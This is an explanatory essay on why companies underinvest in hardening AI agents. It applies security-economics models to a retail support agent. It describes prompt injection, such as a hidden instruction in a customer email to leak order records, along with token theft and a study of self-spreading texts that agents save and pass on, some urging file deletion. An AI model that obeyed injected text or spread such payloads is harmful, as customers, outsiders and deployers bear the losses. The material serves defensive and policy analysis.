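# Security externalities when companies deploy poorly hardened AI agents

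## What is a deployer expected to secure in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and handle purchasing. The deployer is the organisation that connects an agent to its own data, accounts and users. It decides how much to spend on hardening, meaning measures that make the agent harder to compromise or limit the damage from a compromise. When an attacker takes over an agent, part of the loss can fall on people who had no say in that spending. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. The concern is that externalities lead deployers to underinvest, spending less on security than would minimise the total loss to everyone affected.

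Companies have automated work for decades, but within narrow limits. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) points out that once an ad-buying platform or trading bot had been designed, an observer could list most of its possible actions and failures. Nobody can write that list in advance for an agent, because it works out its intermediate steps as it goes.

### The parts of a support agent

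For example, an online retailer might put an agent in charge of its customer-support inbox. The agent reads incoming email, queries the customer database and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked.

Rescorla (2026) explains the loop that follows to non-specialists in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Ordinary software called the framework (also called a harness or an agent wrapper) sends the model the retailer's standing instructions, the text of the email, and a list of the available tools with descriptions. The model returns structured text that names a tool, here the database query. The framework runs the query and passes the order record back to the model. The model's next output names the refund tool and an amount, and the framework runs that too. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary reply, which the framework emails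 to the customer. The model only produces text, and the framework turns some of that text into actions, such as querying the database or issuing the refund.

Several organisations stand behind this one exchange:

| Layer | Its job in the support agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces the text that selects each action | The model provider, which trains it and usually runs it |
| Framework | Runs the loop, keeps memory, calls the tools | The framework maker writes it; the deployer configures it |
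| Tools | Query the database, issue refunds, send email | The tool vendor, or the deployer if it builds its own |
| Hosting | Supplies the servers and the network | The cloud host; the deployer sets the access rules |
| Accounts and permissions | Fix which records and how much money the agent can reach | The deployer |
| Requests | Start the loop | The end user, here anyone who knows the support address |

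The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work along similar lines. The Forum, an industry body of model developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility, a term cloud companies already use for their formal division of duties. It gives deployers the conventional controls: running the agent in an isolated environment, limiting its access, checking inputs and outputs, monitoring for unusual behaviour and keeping records. A retailer cannot retrain the model and may not be able to change a vendor's tool, but it decides what the agent can reach. According to the Forum, that determines how far the damage spreads. The same attack could achieve little against a tightly confined agent but empty the files of one with broad access and stored passwords.

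### Access tokens and excessive permissions

The agent logs in to the payment service with an access token, a stored credential that lets one program act in another service on a user's behalf. Services often issue these tokens through a standard called OAuth. The payment service usually checks the token but not who sent it, so a thief with a copy can issue refunds as the agent.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that tokens are easier to steal when a company leaves them unchanged for long periods, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with five other cyber agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies add that an intruder who acts under a trusted agent's identity leaves records that look legitimate, which delays discovery.

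How much an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on what it gives access to, and the agencies find that organisations often grant too much access at the design stage. They mention a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. One of their hypothetical cases, similar to the retailer's, involves a series of ordinary faults, most of which the deployer was responsible for preventing. An organisation builds an agent to sort support tickets, adds a scheduling component from an outside vendor without reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent continues to rely on the old authorisation. Because the agent isn't isolated from neighbouring agents, the attacker can move to those that handle billing and refunds.

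### Prompt injection

An attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need to steal its token. One way to do this is prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. For example, someone could write to the retailer about a kettle and add, in white type on a white background, an instruction to look up the last hundred orders and put the names and addresses in the reply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a similar example and notes that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since they can send one message to a thousand inboxes and compromise each agent that acts on it.

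Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a flaw that programmers know how to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C explains why language models have no equivalent safeguard in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model takes in one sequence of text and repeatedly predicts the next fragment. The retailer's instructions and the customer's email sit in the same sequence. Developers put markers between them and train the model to favour the instructions, but this only makes the model tend to follow them, and no mechanism stops the email from changing the output.

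A "confused deputy" is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Security engineers can usually fix this flaw, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", and that designers should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

The support agent's worst case is bad. The Frontier Model Forum cites a rule of thumb that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": the danger rises sharply when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A customer support agent needs all three, and this one can also pay out money.

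### Whether a better model would fix it

Providers and security agencies broadly agree that training can lower the risk of prompt injection but that nobody knows how to remove it. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI compared the problem to online scams and thought it unlikely ever to be fully solved. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still listed it among the risks of agents in July. That month, Rescorla doubted that a robust defence is feasible with current model designs.

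Test results have still improved a great deal. The Decoder's news article *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios that Anthropic tried. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Attackers succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. The deployer's choice of model is therefore a security decision.

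The 1.0% figure does not measure the retailer's risk. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In its own results, Opus 5's rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder, and the same model scored 4.8% on a later version of the benchmark with 670 more attacks, though other changes to the test may explain some of the rise. An attacker can also send as many attempts as they like to a public inbox.

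Some designs don't rely on the model to resist manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum describes one called CaMeL, which turns the trusted user's command into a small program and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. This tracking prevents text from an email from silently triggering a forbidden action. Rescorla considers such defences partial at best, because they block harmful actions but leave the model's judgements open to influence. This matters for refunds, because whether a complaint deserves one depends on the complainant's own words.

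### Hardening measures and their price

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out the support agent, which handles personal data and money. A retailer that goes ahead anyway can choose from a fairly settled list of protections, but nearly all of them reduce the speed or convenience that made the agent attractive.

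Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of a security vendor, gives the example of an agent that prepares for meetings by reading email. It needs a tool for reading email but not one for writing it. The retailer could cap refunds at $50 and limit each lookup to the order of the customer who wrote in. That takes engineering time and sends every unusual case back to staff. David C endorses a stricter rule, under which an agent that reads a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could not issue refunds, because the stranger cannot, and the retailer would lose much of the agent's usefulness.

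Isolation separates the parts of an agent system so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. A retailer might have one agent read email and pass a short structured request to another that handles refunds. The system would check each request at the handover, and neither agent could alter the logs. The retailer would have to pay for more infrastructure, and replies would be slower.

Human approval requires a person to authorize costly or hard-to-reverse actions before the agent takes them. The agencies insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Approval adds labor costs and delays. If the retailer issues 2,000 refunds a day and a clerk spends one minute on each, approval takes 33 hours of work a day, or about four full-time staff. The Frontier Model Forum also worries that tired reviewers will approve requests without checking them,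 creating an illusion of oversight.

Restricting outbound connections limits where the agent can send data. An internal assistant can work without access to most of the internet. The support agent has to answer people it has never heard from, so the retailer can at most limit it to replying to the sender, who in an attack is the attacker. The restriction helps only if the agent's access to records is also narrow, and it may stop the agent from opening a courier's tracking page.

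Short-lived credentials expire when a job ends, so a stolen token is nearly useless. They require a system to issue them and an extra check at each use, and they are poorly suited to recurring work that depends on standing permission. They don't protect against instructions injected through an email, because the agent holds a valid token when it follows them.

Logging prevents few attacks by itself, but it shortens them and lets the retailer reconstruct what happened. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output along with every tool call, since attackers usually need several tries and the failed calls reveal them. The agencies concede that such logs grow very large and repetitive, which makes useful signals hard to find. Storing the logs costs less than paying people to read the alerts and protecting the logs, which are another store of customer data.

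Patching covers the framework, the tools and the model. It takes staff time and repeated testing, because a new model can behave differently in a workflow that used to be safe. Updating without review is also risky. Unit 42 describes attackers who take over a trusted tool's code and wait for users to install the next version, and it advises reviewing locally run open-source tools again at each update.

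Unit 42 says enterprises face the question of how few controls they can put on agents without seriously undermining their return on investment. Many deployers would probably recognise that question as their own, but it leaves out the effects on people outside the company.

### Whose losses

Suppose the email about the kettle works, and the attacker gets refunds, a batch of customer records and a way to send messages from the retailer's address. The retailer pays for the refunds and the investigation, and may lose some future sales. Because it bears these losses itself, it has good reason to weigh them when it sets its security budget.

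The retailer's customers lose privacy, and some will lose money to fraudsters who can quote a real order number. They chose the shop, but they had no say in what the agent could access and no way to inspect it. The retailer bears some of their loss through compensation or lost business, and the rest is an externality.

A compromised agent can also harm people who never dealt with the shop, such as those whose addresses are in the database because a customer once sent them a gift. Other people can receive convincing fraudulent messages from a genuine company address. A supplier may also find an intruder in its own systems because they accept the agent's token. In a similar medical example from Rescorla, software that transcribes a patient's visit can pass the recording through a transcription company and a model provider, though the patient deals only with the clinic.

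The protections reduce losses for different parties. A cap on refunds saves the retailer money but doesn't help a customer whose address has leaked. Limiting each lookup to one order protects customers and gift recipients, and limiting whom the agent can email mostly protects strangers. A retailer that ranked these measures by its own savings would probably start with the cap.

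## Why would a rational deployer spend too little on security?

A retailer that counts only its own losses may pick the wrong security measures and will stop spending too early, even if it is careful and well informed. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides the standard model of how a single firm decides how much to spend on security. The model is not about AI, but it applies to any system that a firm can pay to make safer.

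### What one firm would spend

The firm in the model knows how much a breach would cost it, how likely a breach is with its current protection, and how much each further dollar would lower that likelihood. It chooses the amount of extra spending, z, that makes this sum as small as possible:

z + (probability of a breach after spending z) × (the firm's loss from a breach)

Gordon and Loeb assume that security spending has diminishing returns. Each dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it, and no finite amount brings that probability to zero. The firm therefore keeps spending until one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar.

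Suppose a breach of the retailer's support agent would cost the retailer $400,000, and the probability of a breach is 0.5 / (1 + z/50,000), where z is the retailer's extra spending on security in dollars. With no extra spending, the probability is 50% and the expected loss is $200,000. The first $50,000 cuts the probability to 25% and saves $100,000. Another $50,000 would cut it to about 17% but save only about $33,000. The retailer's best choice is to spend $50,000 and accept a 25% chance of a breach, because any further spending would cost it more than it saved.

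Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is a limit on this spending. For two broad families of curves relating security spending to risk, they prove that a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect if it did nothing. The retailer's $50,000 is within this limit, at 25% of its $200,000 expected loss. The 37% is a maximum, though people sometimes treat it as a target, and for most curves in the two families the best figure is well below it.

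The ceiling also depends on assumptions that may not hold for agents. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm cares only about average outcomes, that no breach could ruin it, that basic security is already in place, and that the firm can buy more in small amounts. Some hardening can't be bought that way. Separating the agent that reads email from the system that pays refunds might require rebuilding both, and a half-finished rebuild would provide no protection. If a $190,000 rebuild removed the whole $200,000 expected loss, the retailer should pay for it, even though it costs 95% of that loss.

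### Adding the losses of outsiders

Now suppose the same breach would cost customers, suppliers and strangers $1.2 million. This figure excludes any compensation the retailer would pay and any future sales it would lose, because its $400,000 already includes those costs. The table shows what happens at different levels of spending.

| Security spending | Breach probability | Cost to the retailer (spending plus its expected loss) | Cost to everyone |
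|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| $50,000 | 25% | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| $100,000 | 16.7% | $167,000 | $367,000 |
| $150,000 | 12.5% | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| $200,000 | 10% | $240,000 | $360,000 |

Spending $150,000 would be best for the retailer and outsiders combined, but the retailer would choose to spend only $50,000. The extra $100,000 would reduce outsiders' expected losses by $150,000 but the retailer's by only $50,000. The retailer would be no better off spending $150,000 than spending nothing, so it has no reason to spend that much unless someone makes it pay for outsiders' losses. A model provider faces a similar tradeoff when deciding how much to spend on resistance to prompt injection.

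Even the best amount of security spending leaves a one-in-eight chance of a breach that would cost outsiders $1.2 million, so such a breach does not prove that the deployer spent too little.

In a 2015 paper on externalities and underinvestment by private firms, Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou applied the 37% ceiling to the combined losses of the firm and outsiders, so each dollar of expected outside loss raises the ceiling by about 37 cents. In the retailer's case, the ceiling rises by $221,000, while the best level of spending rises by $100,000. An externality can justify a much larger security budget, but under these assumptions it can't justify spending as much as the harm.

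The gap between private and social spending can still be very wide, as the other family of curves from 2002 shows. These curves describe information that becomes extremely expensive to protect once it is highly exposed. If v is the probability of a breach with no extra spending, spending z dollars lowers it to v^(1 + z/100,000). Gordon and Loeb calculate that a firm with $400,000 at stake would spend nothing if v were below about 0.1, because its protection is already good, or above about 0.7, because each dollar achieves too little.

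An agent that reads strangers' email and has broad permissions could plausibly fall in the upper range. If v is 0.8, the retailer spends nothing. Including the $1.2 million of outside losses raises the best amount to about $470,000, which would lower the probability from 80% to 28%. This spending is just under 37% of the combined expected loss of $1.28 million, but about half of the outsiders' share. The ceiling limits total spending but doesn't guarantee a small shortfall.

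All of this assumes that protecting one firm does not harm others. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) argues that firms can spend too much on defence when it merely diverts attackers to other targets, but does not derive this formally.

### Choosing how much to deploy

A firm that can't protect an agent at a reasonable price has another option, which is to use it less. Gordon and Loeb take the firm's systems as given. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets the firm choose both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend defending it. The firm's profit is:

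(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α / (α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here α is the extent of deployment, d is spending on defence, θ is the AI's capability, and μ is how ready the organisation is to use it. The loss index, λ, is higher when a breach would do the firm more damage, for example because its systems are poorly separated from one another.

The first two terms are the gain from using AI minus the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The third is the expected loss from a breach, which is the probability of a breach, α / (α + d), times the damage, λαθ. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in, and defence closes some of them. The last term is the cost of the defence. All the quantities are index numbers, so a deployment of 2 doesn't mean two agents or $2 million.

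Capability appears in the damage term because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access and more freedom to act. He presents this as a condition for his model to apply and does not claim that it is always true. A firm that kept its agent's permissions narrow as the underlying AI model improved would break the link between capability and damage.

For any level of deployment, the firm's best defence per unit deployed is √(λθ) − 1, or zero if λθ is 1 or less. When the firm invests in defence, the probability of a breach is 1/√(λθ). That probability doesn't depend on how much AI the firm deploys, because the firm increases its defence in proportion to deployment. Its best level of deployment is then θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), compared with θ + μ if there were no cyber risk.

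Choi represents outsiders' losses with a parameter, e, the amount they lose for each dollar the firm loses. Someone choosing on behalf of everyone would solve the same problem as the firm, but with (1 + e)λ in place of λ.

### A financial-services example

Choi illustrates the model with several industries. For financial services, he sets capability and readiness at 2 and the loss index at 1.25. The index comes from IBM's 2024 estimates, which put the average cost of a breach at $6.08 million in financial services and $4.88 million worldwide. He sets e at 1, so outsiders lose as much as the firm.

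Choi assumes the values of e, which range from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for healthcare, and gives no source for them. The example shows how the parts of the problem interact, but it can't establish how much real banks underinvest.

Choi's formulas give these results:

| | Firm's own choice | Regulator controls only deployment | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 1.84 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
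| Defence per unit deployed | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.24 |
| Total defence | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Breach probability | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Firm's profit | 1.69 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | 2.91 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Profit minus outsiders' loss | −1.22 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The breach probabilities cover only the additional exposure that AI creates, so a figure of 0.63 means the firm leaves 63% of that exposure undefended.

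Without cyber risk, the firm would deploy 4 units. Its own expected losses reduce that to 1.84, which is still more than three times the social optimum, and each unit has less than half the socially optimal defence. With these numbers, the firm's AI causes more harm to outsiders than it earns the firm in profit.

The firm spends too little on security for the amount of AI it deploys. It deploys 1.84 units of AI and chooses a defence level of 1.07, but the right level for that scale would be 2.27. The firm's total defence is still higher than the social optimum of 0.65, because at the optimum there is much less AI to defend. Anyone looking for underinvestment in real companies would have to compare security spending with the amount of AI in use and the access it has, since a large budget alone proves little.

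In the retail example, by contrast, total defence is higher at the social optimum than at the firm's choice, at 0.82 compared with 0.50. The loss index is 0.71 and e is 0.3. Moving to the social optimum, deployment falls only from 2.62 to 2.28, while defence per unit rises from 0.19 to 0.36. In both industries, the firm spends too little per unit deployed.

### What a regulator could change

The middle column of the financial-services table shows a second-best result, the best a regulator can achieve without controlling everything that matters. Here the regulator can limit deployment, but the firm still chooses its own defence. The firm keeps spending 0.58 per unit because the limit doesn't change its incentive to defend each unit. To compensate, the regulator has to cut deployment to 0.26, half the social optimum, which removes most of the harm but also most of the benefit of using AI.

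Regulating only defence doesn't work much better. If the regulator required 1.24 of defence per unit and left deployment to the firm, Choi's equations imply that the firm would deploy 1.65 units, which is too many. The breach probability would fall to 0.45, but outsiders' losses would still exceed the firm's profit by 0.49. To reach the optimum, the firm has to face outsiders' losses both when it decides how much to deploy and when it decides how much to spend on defence.

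Choi prefers policies that limit the damage a breach can do, such as requirements for narrow permissions and separated data. In the model, these policies lower λ. Halving λ to 0.625 would make safer use of AI much more profitable, so the firm would expand its deployment to 2.76 and its profit would rise to 3.82, before the cost of the improvements. Outsiders' expected losses would also rise slightly, from 2.91 to 3.09, because the extra deployment would outweigh the reduction in damage per unit. Society as a whole would still come out ahead by 0.73.

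A firm may need a rule to make it improve containment, even though it benefits from the improvement itself. Choi argues that each step in reorganising old systems costs more than the last, so the firm makes the cheap improvements and then stops. He calls this "rational security debt". A company could know that its agent has too much access, know roughly what that access might cost it, and still be right, by its own figures, to delay the repair.

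Better AI can widen the gap between private and social choices. Choi's main finding is that a firm facing heavy breach losses may deploy less AI as it becomes more capable, because the added danger outweighs the added productivity. In the financial-services example, the firm's deployment falls only until capability reaches 1.25, while the socially optimal deployment keeps falling until capability reaches 2.5. If capability rises from 2 to 2.5, the firm expands its deployment from 1.84 to 1.96, while the social optimum falls from 0.53 to 0.50.

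These results come from a deliberately simple model in which the attacker never adapts and AI never helps with defence. Choi also leaves out competitors, though he notes that rivals could push a firm into adopting a system that lowers the firm's value.

Choi also makes a simplification that matters more for the support agent, treating defence as a single quantity that lowers everyone's losses in the same proportion. The retailer's worked example did the same. Real measures differ in whom they protect, so a retailer could spend the socially best amount on security and still leave outsiders exposed by choosing measures that do little to protect them.

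### When ignoring security advice makes sense

Declining extra security can be sensible rather than foolish or selfish. Security experts had long complained that ordinary computer users chose weak passwords and ignored warnings. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that these users were behaving rationally, because the effort of following security advice outweighed the harm it prevented.

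Herley's clearest example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. Experts told users to check web addresses carefully. Herley cites an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, and he assumes each victim lost ten hours recovering. That averages about 2.2 minutes per user a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much. Even if the checks stopped every attack, users as a group would spend more time than they saved.

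Users also had little money at stake, because banks generally refunded what thieves took. Careless users could have created an externality by leaving banks to pay, but ignoring the advice was still the right choice for users and banks combined. Herley puts their direct phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year. A minute a day from 180 million American adults, valued at twice the minimum wage, comes to $15.9 billion a year.

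Herley's title can mislead here because he mostly uses "externalities" to mean indirect burdens, such as the time users spend following advice, rather than harm to outsiders.

His method still applies to deployers. The retailer's staff would need about 12,000 hours a year to approve every refund. At $14.50 an hour, the rate Herley used in 2009, that would cost $176,000 a year, and a clerk would cost more today. If the approvals prevented only $100,000 of bad refunds a year, the retailer would be right to drop them. Outsiders would have little reason to complain, because the retailer pays for the bad refunds itself.

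The answer can change when an attacker uses the agent against other people. Herley gives a similar example about spammers. A campaign of 350 million messages brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each wasted two seconds, recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000. The spammer had no reason to care about that loss, and a retailer whose hijacked agent sent such messages would also bear little of it, apart from damage to its reputation. Herley's case for ignoring security advice is strong when the calculation includes everyone who would be hurt, as it mostly does in the phishing example. His conclusion doesn't carry over to a deployer that leaves outsiders out of its calculation.

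An externality causes a rational deployer to underinvest when a security measure costs more than it would save the deployer but less than it would save everyone together. The retailer's extra $100,000 of spending falls in this range, since it would save the retailer $50,000 and everyone together $200,000. If a measure costs less than it would save the deployer alone, a rational deployer will buy it without any pressure. If it costs more than it would save everyone, the deployer is right to refuse it, so a refusal alone doesn't show underinvestment.

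### When the firm is simply wrong

The argument so far assumes that the firm knows its own risk, but real firms often don't. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to estimate the probability that an attack will occur or succeed, and that potential losses are also hard to estimate. Herley found that nobody knew how often many common attacks succeeded. Agents are newer than passwords, so their deployers probably have even less evidence to use.

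A firm that underestimates its own risk will underinvest even if no outsider could be hurt. Suppose the retailer believes its starting risk is 12.5% when it is really 50%. The table shows what it would spend, depending on whether it also had to pay for the $1.2 million of outside losses.

| | Retailer pays only its own losses | Retailer also pays outsiders' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the risk is 12.5% | $0 | $50,000 |
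| Knows the risk is 50% | $50,000 | $150,000 |

Accurate information about its own risk raises the retailer's spending from nothing to $50,000, and the retailer benefits. More of this information won't raise spending further, because $50,000 is the retailer's best choice. Making the retailer pay for outside losses, for instance through liability, also raises spending to $50,000 if the retailer still has the risk wrong. Spending reaches $150,000 only when the retailer both has accurate information and pays for outside losses.

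The right remedy for low spending depends on its cause. A firm that misjudges its own risk needs testing, incident reports or advice, and it should welcome them. If the firm understands its risk and leaves the cost to others, a warning won't change its spending because it already knows the risk. It has to be charged for the harm or regulated, and it will probably resist. Charging may achieve little, though, if a firm doesn't know how to prevent the harm.

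The externality may also explain why a deployer knows little about the harm a breach would do to others. A deployer has a reason to investigate its own likely losses, because misjudging them costs it money. It has much less reason to find out what a breach would cost a supplier or a stranger whose data it holds, because it doesn't count those losses when deciding how much to spend on security. Telling the deployer about them would therefore not by itself give it a reason to pay to prevent them.

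A firm can also overestimate its losses. A nervous retailer that put its own loss at $1.6 million would spend $150,000 without any outside pressure, which happens to be the social optimum. Conflicts inside a firm can also lead it to underspend, even without an externality or a misjudgement by the company as a whole. Gordon and Loeb mention that their model leaves out conflicts between senior managers and the head of security. A sales director who gets credit for launching the agent, and no blame for a breach two years later, may push for less security than the company would want.

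A firm's response to a credible test of its own agent would help distinguish these explanations, which the size of its security budget can't do. If the firm quickly narrows the agent's permissions, it had probably misjudged the risk. If it reads the results and changes nothing, the remaining measures may cost more than their total benefit, or they may be worth the cost only when benefits to people outside the firm are counted.

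## How do weak agents at one firm change the risk and choices of others?

Some of the outsiders who could suffer from the retailer's breach are companies with their own agents and security budgets. The retailer's support agent might ask a warehouse company's agent to send a replacement kettle, and each might accept the other's tokens. An attacker who compromises one agent can then pivot, which means using one compromised system to reach another that trusts it. The retailer's precautions therefore affect both the warehouse company's risk and how much that company should spend on its own precautions.

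### Two firms that trust each other

When one firm's security affects the risk and choices of others, economists call it interdependent security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) modelled it with airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screened its own passengers' bags could still receive a bomb in a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 arrived that way.

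Their figures also work for the retailer and the warehouse company. An unprotected firm has a 20% chance of a direct breach (p). An unprotected partner adds a 10% chance of a breach through that partner (q). A breach costs the firm 1,000 (L), perhaps in thousands of dollars, and a second breach adds nothing to the loss. Protection costs c and removes only the direct risk. The table gives each firm's expected cost, with the retailer's first, at two prices of protection.

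| Retailer | Warehouse company | Formula | c = 210 | c = 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects | Protects | c; c | 210; 210 | 190; 190 |
| Protects | Does not | c + qL; pL | 310; 200 | 290; 200 |
| Does not | Protects | pL; c + qL | 200; 310 | 200; 290 |
| Does not | Does not | pL + (1 − p)qL for each | 280; 280 | 280; 280 |

The 280 is made up of 200 for the firm's direct risk and 80 for the risk from its partner, because a breach at the partner matters only in the 80% of cases where the firm hasn't already had its own.

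When protection costs 210, the retailer saves money by going without it, whatever its partner does. It pays 200 instead of 210 if the partner protects, and 280 instead of 310 if the partner doesn't. The warehouse company faces the same costs. In this prisoner's dilemma, neither firm buys protection and each expects to lose 280, although each would pay only 210 if both bought it.

At a price of 190, buying protection lowers a firm's total cost if its partner has protection (190 against 200) but raises it if its partner doesn't (290 against 280). This creates two Nash equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. In one, both firms buy protection, and in the other, neither does. The firms can remain unprotected even if both know that protecting together would be better, because neither wants to go first.

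A small charge on unprotected firms would be enough to persuade them to pay for protection. The charge would have to exceed 10 when protection costs 190, and 30 when protection costs 210. Both amounts are well below the 80 to 100 that an unprotected firm costs its partner.

The results depend on the assumption that protection can't stop a breach arriving through a partner. Most airlines at the time had no procedure for rescreening transferred bags, but Kunreuther and Heal note that El Al rescreened them. A retailer could do something similar by treating a partner's agent as untrusted and strictly limiting what it can request. The retailer's own protection would then be worth nearly the full 200 again, but its dealings with partners would be slower.

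### How many firms have to move first

In a larger group, a few firms that protect themselves first can lead the rest to do the same. Suppose ten firms face these risks, protection costs 190, and each unprotected firm has a 10% chance of passing a breach to one of its nine partners, but never to more than one. Protection then becomes worthwhile for a firm once five others have it. If five firms agree to start, the other five will follow without any pressure. Until they do, each early mover has an expected cost of about 244, compared with 277 if nobody protects and 190 once everyone does.

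*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when this kind of tipping can occur among firms that differ. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) also shows that the smallest group able to tip the rest is the cheapest one to move. A trade association is one way to organise such a group. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' association could require screening and that its members could refuse transferred bags from airlines outside the scheme. A large payment company could likewise refuse requests from agents that lack certain protections.

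Computer networks are harder to tip toward protection because a hacker inside one machine can often reach all the others, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Suppose a network has ten firms, and each unprotected firm has a separate 10% chance of infecting every partner. If protection costs 190, a firm will buy it only when the other nine already have it. At 150, seven others must already have it. When no other firm is protected, protection is worth only about 77 to a firm, and that value approaches zero as the network grows.

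Agents are probably closer to the computer network, since an attacker can send the same malicious text to every partner with almost no extra effort. But most agents don't trust every firm in the economy. Kunreuther and Heal similarly note that a fire in a building usually reaches only the nearest flats. For a firm with three unprotected partners, protection is still worth 146.

### When first movers cannot help

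Tipping works only if a firm's decision depends on what its partners do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes a network in which firms' decisions don't depend on what their partners do. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the monograph is preliminary and gives their own views.

In their Theorem 5.22, each firm chooses what share of its own risk to remove, and the cost rises with the square of that share. A compromise can travel along any chain of connections, growing weaker at each step. The results are:

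- The firm's own choice: (wλ/κ) × M
- The best choice for everyone: (wλ/κ) × z

Here w is the loss from a breach, λ is the firm's starting risk, and κ measures how quickly prevention becomes expensive. M is 1, for the firm's own risk, plus any risk that leaves the firm and comes back to it. z is larger because it also includes the risk that reaches other firms. The firm underinvests because it ignores this additional risk.

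For example, suppose a supplier's agent passes one-fifth of its remaining risk to each of five retailers, and the retailers pass none back, so M is 1 and z is 2. If the supplier would choose to remove 40% of its risk, it would be best for the group as a whole if it removed 80%. The retailers can't infect anyone, so if they also choose 40%, they are already removing the right amount.

A regulator can close the gap between the security each firm chooses and the level that is best for everyone by making that level the firm's mandatory minimum. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 200 firms with an average of six outgoing connections, such minimums reduced expected harm by 39.1%. The parameters are illustrative, so this percentage is not an estimate of what a real rule would achieve. To set the minimums, a regulator would have to know which firms could infect which others, because a single minimum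 for all firms would require too little of the supplier or too much of the retailers.

The theorem assumes that every firm would lose the same amount from a breach, that attackers don't react to the floor, and that losses from separate breaches add up. The last assumption explains why first movers can't tip the network. A firm that removes a tenth of its own risk saves the same amount whether or not its partners are protected. In Kunreuther and Heal's game, a second breach adds no further loss, so a partner's weakness makes the firm's own protection less valuable.

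Agents can cause losses that grow little after the first theft, as well as losses that grow with each theft. A second thief who copies the same customer database adds fairly little harm, but one who issues refunds takes more money. Voluntary agreements look more promising for the first kind of loss than for the second.

### Can a compromise spread from agent to agent?

The risk that one firm's weak agents pose to others depends on how easily a compromise spreads between firms. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines one possible route, in which text induces an agent to save it and pass it on. The researchers came from Anthropic, its fellows programme and EPFL, a Swiss university.

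In one experiment, pairs of agents in separate, isolated environments exchanged messages. The software erased their conversations after every session, so only their files carried over. One file held the agent's standing instructions, which it could edit and received again at the start of each session. The researchers planted a text in this file for the first agent, then let that agent exchange messages with several uninfected agents. The newly infected agents then met others, and so on. To find texts that spread well, the researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most successful ones. Four of the texts called for specific actions, ranging from writing an advert for a cryptocurrency to deleting files.

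Agents that had saved the text in their standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in an ordinary file, mostly because the latter never mentioned it. As a rough rule, an infection grows if each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents, where p is the chance of transmission. This threshold is about two agents at 55% and six at 17%.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text, deleted it from its own file and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, so a firm can't assume a more capable model will be safer.

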